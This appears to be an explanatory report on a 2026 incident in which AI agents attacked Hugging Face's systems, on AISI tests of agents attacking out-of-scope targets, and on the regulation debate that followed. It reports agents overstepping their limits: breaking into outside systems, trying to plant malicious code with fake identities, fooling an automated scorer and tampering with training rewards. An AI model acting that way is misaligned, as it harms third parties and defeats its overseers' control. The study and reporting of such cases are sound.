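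METR's account has gaps. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models in the attack. The three caught it making errors and describing the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material before publication, though METR says it flagged any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

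### Other breaches

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left a testing environment connected to the open internet. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports both cases.

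On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI found that agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

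These figures do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents what they must not do online, and errors in some prompts made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence. Still, in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

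### Measuring the behaviour in simulations

AISI then studied the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where agents could harm only imitation targets, again with the filters switched off. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed systems were in scope. Help Net Security adds that Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

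AISI considers the main limitation of these results to be that a model may notice it is in a simulation. The model might then attack because nothing real is at stake, or behave well because it thinks it is being tested. The 29.2% figure could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real-world behavior.

OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security firm Socket. OpenAI describes Astra as the better aligned of the two. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the two organisations ran different tests. Nobody has shown which test better reflects how people will use the model.

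A further AISI test, published on 1 December, measured whether AI agents could break into a simulated company network when instructed to. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

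This result matters most for misuse, because a criminal using such a model without safeguards would need little skill. But the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error started the models further inside it than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

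According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the British prime minister had already seen the findings when saying, the day before publication, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. The Turkish broadcaster adds that an AI-assisted cyberattack had hit Britain's benefits department the previous week. On the fifth day, millions of claimants still could not use many of its online services. The government had not said who was responsible.

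### From an incident to a probability

These events are hard to summarize with one number, because even the July attack yields very different rates depending on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents that OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that more than 90% joined. Neither figure predicts what a different model would do with a different task or measures the chance of human extinction.

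How far an incident should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it would be if the danger were real. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will eventually escape human control. She thinks an incident like July's was 90% likely to have happened by now if the danger is real, and 45% likely if it is not, since careless security could also cause one. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 are dangerous and 45 of those have the incident, while 950 are safe and about 428 of those have it. The incident therefore happens in about 473 worlds, of which 45 are dangerous, so she should raise her estimate to about 9.5%. If she thinks the incident was equally likely either way, she should stay at 5%. These figures are invented, but they show how two people can accept every fact in METR's report and still disagree about whether to worry.

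The attack is much stronger evidence for the modest claim that a leading developer can lose track of its own systems. OpenAI's agents spent three days inside another company's infrastructure, and OpenAI took another week to find out. But the attack did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI stopped the test once it understood what was happening, and within five days it had stopped running the research model behind most of the attack.

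The transcripts are also relevant to Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents that METR's classifier examined, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Agents with a very narrow goal sought extra access because it might be useful. But the transcripts offer little support for the stronger claim Thorstad disputes, that such systems would go on to disempower humanity. The agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

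### A warning shot or a security failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. On this reading, the models have acquired a disposition that better security will not remove. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with their surroundings instead of doing the task as intended. This kind of probing became more common in one of the training runs. A more capable model with the same habit could do more damage and might hide it better.

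Others see an ordinary security failure, in which a company ran powerful hacking tools in an insecure environment and neglected the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall by more than 99% when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers use. If those results hold up, much of the remedy is better engineering. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to work on it.

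Hugging Face caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the power of the developers' products, but this order of events makes that hard to believe.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them continued after noting that the attack was outside their task. However, a worrying disposition in one research model under unusual pressure does not show that most advanced models will share it. Both readings may be partly right.

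If security is the main problem, incidents should become rare as developers seal their test environments, and agents with solvable tasks and clear instructions should stay within bounds. Astra occasionally attacked in AISI's simulation after AISI had spelled out the limits, which counts somewhat against the security explanation. If disposition is the main problem, newer models should do as badly or worse on the same test even with all the usual safeguards on, and some should start to deceive their overseers or resist being stopped. To check this, an outside body would have to give successive models an identical test, because AISI's and OpenAI's results currently conflict on whether Astra is an improvement.

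Investigators could learn more from training records than from further incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, whether the developer's planned fix deals with the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's own investigation answered none of these questions because they were outside the terms it had agreed with OpenAI.

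## What technology founders have argued

Some founders of the leading AI companies asked for government oversight years before any AI agent attacked another company. They have since changed their minds about which risks they fear most, which policies they want and who should be in charge.

### Early calls, 2014 to 2023

Elon Musk was among the first technology founders to make this case. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might need regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international, to stop people from doing something very foolish. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. He said regulators usually step in after years of accidents and public anger, which would be too late with AI. He wanted a government agency to learn what the companies were doing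 before it wrote rules, but his proposal left open which systems those rules would cover.

Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that his worst fear was that the AI industry would cause significant harm to the world. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also asked for outside audits and for tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. He said small companies, researchers and open-source projects should not carry the same burden. OpenAI later opposed a California bill with similar features, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, though he allows that the company may have objected to regulation by a state more than to the bill's aim.

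Six days after the testimony, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international version of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI might surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They thought this could put human existence at risk, so they wanted an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would cover every project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, which is close to what Amodei called "pacing" three years later.

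Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licence and face no audit. The founders placed the systems of 2023 below it because they thought the risks were like those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was therefore proposing strict control of systems nobody had built, but not of the products it was selling. That is consistent if the danger begins at superintelligence, but it placed no burden on the company at the time. The founders also wanted people around the world to decide democratically what limits AI systems should have, but admitted they didn't know how to arrange this.

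Dario Amodei put more weight on misuse. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI on a grand scale, especially in biology, and recommended a testing and auditing regime.

### From transparency to the power to block a release

By January 2026, Amodei was warning of greater dangers than before but asking for less regulation. In a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, he warned that humanity was about to gain almost unimaginable power and might not be mature enough to handle it. Yet SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wanted to start with a transparency law requiring every frontier company to disclose its safety practices.

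In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had backed disclosure rather than a detailed law. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argued that a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would at least produce evidence for a better law later. He now thought that evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he considered a threat to banks, infrastructure and national security.

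The new proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to let a qualified outside body test any model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. It could use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Amodei has reason to want that protection, since the same essay warns that AI could help a government seize power, for example with armed drones that obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse.

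He would have the state regulate the most capable models more tightly but loosen the rules on some of what people make with them. He expects AI to produce more new drugs than medical regulators can handle, and he wants them to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. He also said that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, which would call for harsher measures, but he thought it too early to design them.

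Altman was vaguer in the same period. In April he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI. He expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he didn't ask for a licensing agency this time. He also recalled that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and called the worry misplaced in retrospect. Sceptics can fairly cite that admission, because it shows that people inside a leading laboratory have overestimated the danger of their own product before.

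### The employees and the September proposals

Employees pressed for restraint before their chief executives endorsed it. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists among the forerunners of the executives' later proposals. The signatures show that the concern reached well beyond a few famous names, but not how common it was, since employees who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign.

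Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and quit the industry. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that, in a post that spread widely in September, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves. Marketing is an unlikely explanation for his post because he gave up his job, which a chief executive can keep while calling for restraint. His sincerity doesn't make him right about the risk, however.

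On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough now that AI was speeding up its own development. OpenAI was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company said that a fully autonomous version "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. OpenAI wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that it wanted mandatory evaluations before deployment.

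Congress would decide, and OpenAI would support state laws until then. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that the duties would fall on the few laboratories that can afford to build frontier models, not on start-ups, small developers or researchers. OpenAI also said the framework should not restrict open models, which anyone can download. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because if the duties depend on what a model can do, they should also cover a downloadable model that can help to design a pathogen.

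OpenAI's support for regulation has other limits. Lehane wrote in a memo that backing a moratorium on data centres could be the 2028 equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*).

Three days after OpenAI's request, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that gave the debate its slogan. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as AI was helping to build it, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast of what agents could do, so the absence of such an attack in 2027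 would not refute it.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
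3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The second step could be a set of checkpoints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can break into computers at a certain rate, which would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer went further. It adds that Amodei also considered limits on computing power, on the kind of training and on the use of AI to improve AI. He prefers regulation to a voluntary pact because it covers companies that would refuse to join, but he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, since laws take time. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he would also keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft, so that a slowdown doesn't give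 China the lead.

Training would continue under pacing, but Amodei wants researchers to have an extra year or two to study the current models before more dangerous ones exist. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the simpler models of that time.

Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack that prompted the essay, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

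Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily have no such backing. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy. Amodei does ask governments to make evaluators compulsory, which would answer Karpf's objection if the law set penalties and let someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

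### A ceiling on intelligence

In November OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how intelligent AI may become. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on the 22nd that developers should agree not to exceed a common limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He thought AI might produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that safety work could not keep up. He proposed defining the limit by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026).

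A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is the typical probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is one divided by this number, so here it is 4, which is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

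Perplexity is attractive as a regulatory measure because a developer can calculate it for any language model without writing a new exam each time models outgrow the old one. But Pachocki himself admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Comparison is hard partly because the score depends on the text and on how each model divides it into tokens. OpenAI also calculates its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

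The July attack points to a more serious weakness, which is that two models could predict text equally well even if only one had the tendencies that led to the attack. Perplexity might therefore help to decide when a model needs closer examination, but it could not replace that examination.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a policy based on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It has two principles. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models do.

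They think that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This differs from the usual fear of a badly trained machine. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough, and people would still have to decide how large a gap to allow between AI and themselves. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman also fears that one person or company could end up with too much power, a danger that a limit on intelligence would only partly reduce.

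Altman and Brockman leave the number to society and, as Constantin notes, don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Without those details, a company could endorse both principles and change nothing. The essay also gives governments no specific role, although OpenAI had asked Congress for binding rules twelve weeks earlier.

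A few hours earlier, Amodei (2026) had published a more concrete plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* listed five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Public agencies or licensed third parties could block training as well as deployment. According to Diario TI, a company with a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. If every generation were such a leap, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast AI could design them. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding careless companies liable.

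The two companies now agree that some thresholds should require proof of safety, but they differ over who should enforce this. Amodei would rely on the law, while Altman and Brockman, in their November essay, would rely on standards that developers share.

### Why the rules would have to bind everyone

All these proposals rest on the logic of the race game, in which a cautious company loses ground unless its rivals have to be cautious too. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Brockman said separately that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

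This account is plausible, but the founders support it with anecdotes. Altman and Brockman give no figure for what the pause cost. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A leading company can therefore slow down alone for a while. The argument for common rules is stronger for the year or two that Amodei wants, because a rival could overtake in that time.

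American competition law is one reason the companies can't just agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal whatever its motive. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI progress this way, but would view a joint investment in safety research quite differently if each company set its own timetable. Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in June, and Felstead (2026) identified the same obstacle in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Amodei proposes that the government mediate or waive the antitrust rules.

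Many people distrust that request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, and The American Conservative predicts a cartel that would burden new competitors with costs only rich companies can afford. Exempting small developers answers part of this objection, but the exemption would end just as a small company became a serious rival, when established companies have the most to gain from its difficulties.

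How much pacing would protect the leading companies depends on its design. If every company had to stop at the same level of capability until it could prove its models safe, those behind would catch up while the leader waited. If each company could improve only at a fixed rate, the leader would stay ahead. Amodei says coordinated pacing would keep developers from losing commercial advantage, and people worried about a cartel have reason to ask which companies' advantage it would preserve.

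### Why they keep building

It seems odd that the founders keep building AI if they believe their own warnings. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched xAI a few months later. He said at the time that he would have paused AI development if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would build a safer AI himself. By September 2026 xAI had raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

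In 2023, OpenAI's founders argued for building superintelligence because they expected it to make the world much better and thought stopping it would be risky and difficult. In their view, the benefits are so large, and the cost of building it is falling so quickly, that only something like a global surveillance regime could prevent it, and even that might fail.

Amodei gives the fullest answer. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He says a pause would be undesirable and infeasible because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build it safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models, so people who ask whether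 the benefits are worth it are wrong to treat it as fixed.

Amodei concludes from this that a careful company can make the whole industry safer, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made on the day Anthropic did so, is a good example. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Nobody can measure whether the benefit outweighs the acceleration, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

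Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei may be sincere but doesn't think that settles much. Karpf writes that Anthropic is winning the race it deplores and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei, its chief executive, is not worried enough to delay the sale. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk very seriously, attacks Amodei's reasoning in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how Amodei would discover in time that it couldn't. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound everyone, including China.

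Founders give two kinds of reason for continuing to build advanced AI. The first is that somebody worse would build it if they stopped. This explains why one company doesn't stop alone, but it isn't an argument against a law that stops all of them, and it has no force if other countries stop as well. The second is that the benefits are worth having sooner and that careful developers can keep the risk very small. The benefits are real enough to weigh, but the belief about safety most needs evidence, and after the summer of 2026 the public has little reason to accept it on the companies' word. The founders concede this when they demand outside inspection.

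### Executives who reject the case

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has disagreed with Musk since 2017. Shortly after Musk's speech to the governors, Zuckerberg said in a live broadcast that people who spread doomsday scenarios were being irresponsible, because AI would save lives by diagnosing illness and preventing car crashes. In a 2024 letter he argued that open models are safer than closed ones, since many people can examine them for faults, and that large institutions could hold off criminals by running the models on more computers than the criminals had. He also doubted that secrecy would keep American models from China, arguing that they are easy to steal. By 2025 he had changed his position somewhat, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

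Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that secular people in Silicon Valley were using the idea of human-level AI to fill the place of God. This may be true of some of them, but the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is correct. The records of the Hugging Face attack would contain the same evidence whatever the investigators' religion.

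Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. In January 2026 he argued on the No Priors podcast that constant talk of the end of the world scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that companies that ask governments for regulation have a deep conflict of interest. Huang has one too, because Nvidia earns its money from chips and a slowdown in AI would reduce its sales.

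Huang's prediction about investment has not held at OpenAI, where alarm after the July attack moved engineers into security work. He also argues that nobody should develop AI in a dark room and then tell the public it is safe. That argument is strong, and it is close to Amodei's case for embedded evaluators. Amodei would send in inspectors, while Huang would leave the checking to open research. But open research can't check a model that a company keeps to itself, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the July attack.

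## What progressive critics have argued

Progressive critics of the AI industry agree that it needs strict regulation and that its founders should not write the rules, but they disagree about the founders' warnings of extinction. Some consider the warnings baseless and useful to the companies. Others think the warnings may be right, which would make it even more important to take the decision away from the founders. The American socialist magazine Jacobin published both views on consecutive days in September 2026.

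### From "stochastic parrots" to "criti-hype"

Much of the sceptics' case goes back to a 2021 paper in which the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that assemble words from statistical patterns without understanding them. The March 2023 open letter cited this paper in support of a pause. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds instead of what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the public with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They also called for regulation, but for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction. They wanted laws to make developers disclose their training data and to make clear when content comes from a machine.

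Critics of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement raised similar objections two months later. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* lists their concerns as algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and climate damage from running the systems.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres then tried to explain why so many rich technologists talk about extinction. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology that transforms or surpasses humanity. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists think improving the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace all seven to twentieth-century eugenics. They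 argue that accelerationists who promise utopia and "doomers" who warn of extinction share an ideology, and that both use the enormous stakes of the future to excuse harm in the present. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* makes a similar complaint about the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist.

This critique is right about arguments that count trillions of future lives, which can make almost any present harm look small. But nobody needs longtermism to oppose extinction, which would kill the eight billion people alive now. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, says Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes call this grouping a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together contradictory doctrines. Even if Gebru and Torres have the history right, a forecast with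 disreputable origins can still be correct.

The British socialist writer Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction serve AI companies' commercial interests. The website Africa Is a Country reprinted the article as *The extinction pitch* (2026). Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads an industry's exaggerated claims about its product's power. In Seymour's account, the warnings appeal to investors because they imply that a company whose product might end the world must own something extraordinary. He adds that the fear also gives companies a reason to keep building, because if conscientious people stop, reckless ones will go ahead. He accepts that the researchers who sound the alarm believe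 what they say, but this doesn't make their warnings any less profitable for the companies.

Philip Ball's article in Prospect is mainly about authority. Ball was dismayed at how little journalists questioned Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Most journalists assumed that the people who make AI know best. The presenter of the BBC's Newsnight said only "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable".

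The sceptics make four logically independent claims: the forecasts have no basis, warnings of doom promote the product, news coverage treats insiders as the only experts, and talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are happening now.

### Extinction and the "AI oligarchs"

Senator Bernie Sanders usually reaches extinction at the end of a longer list. At a symposium he held in April 2026, he spoke of tens of millions of jobs at risk, lonely young people confiding in chatbots, mass surveillance, and voters who can no longer tell truth from fabrication. He then named the danger he ranks above all of these, that people could lose control of AI with catastrophic consequences, according to Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?*

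On 3 September, Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with a bill to follow. As quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, he bases his case on the companies' own admissions. If their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control of an extremely dangerous technology, he argues, society would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced.

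Sanders defines superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". This definition includes the ability to operate beyond human control, but people disagree about whether anyone can build a superintelligence that stays under control. Altman doesn't want a machine beyond human control either. Under Sanders's wording, the ban might not cover a controllable superintelligence.

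He also argues that people throughout the world, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs," should determine humanity's future. This argument doesn't depend on the odds of disaster, so even someone who puts them at one in a thousand can accept it. But it supports a public decision more than a permanent ban, because a ban the public could never reverse would take away some of the control Sanders wants to give it.

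Sanders uses the word "oligarchs" to connect extinction risk to his older politics. Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, notes that Sanders had recently moved from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs", and thinks there is an audience for this message. Hayward expects that AI will anger graduates by making their skills obsolete, and that this could radicalise people more than poverty does.

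Garrison Lovely, a journalist who has tried for years to interest the left in AI risk, also treats the danger as a question of who holds power. His Jacobin article *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) presents labour disruption and security dangers as problems with a common remedy, which is to take on the industry's concentrated power. He began an earlier cover story for the magazine with Google co-founder Larry Page, who has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist". If some of the richest people in technology don't mind AI replacing humanity, socialists have a fairly obvious reason to care who controls it.

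In *The Nation*, David Futrelle compares the AI incidents disclosed in summer 2026 to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one probably has an infestation (Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). Companies have reasons to keep such incidents quiet, and some breaches came to light only because outsiders found them, so the known cases are probably an undercount. Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. This is a good argument for compulsory incident reports and inspections, but a weaker one about extinction, because even a hundred undisclosed break-ins would not be evidence of a more serious kind of harm. He also writes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack attempted a cover-up, but METR found little sign that they tried to hide the attack from people.

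The two camps hardly differ in their views of the industry's power. The AI Now Institute, which studies the market power of AI companies and doesn't base its case on extinction, also writes of "tech oligarchs" who use AI as an excuse to remake government and devalue work. Both camps have reason to resist federal preemption. Zephyr Teachout, a scholar of monopoly power quoted in The Nation, wants both state and federal laws.

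### Hype and risk can both be real

Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) is the fullest reply to the sceptics from the left. It responds to a post in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game. The post is much blunter than Seymour's essay.

Phillips argues that the possibility that a warning is hype "should not substitute for examining evidence", though he understands why criti-hype seems a reasonable explanation for warnings about AI. He concedes that Silicon Valley spent years and fortunes promoting cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, which came to nothing, and that some of the same people now warn about AI. Earlier predictions of catastrophe from overpopulation, the millennium bug, self-replicating nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider were also wrong. But he says the moral of the boy who cried wolf is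 that wolves are real and that false alarms leave people unprepared for them.

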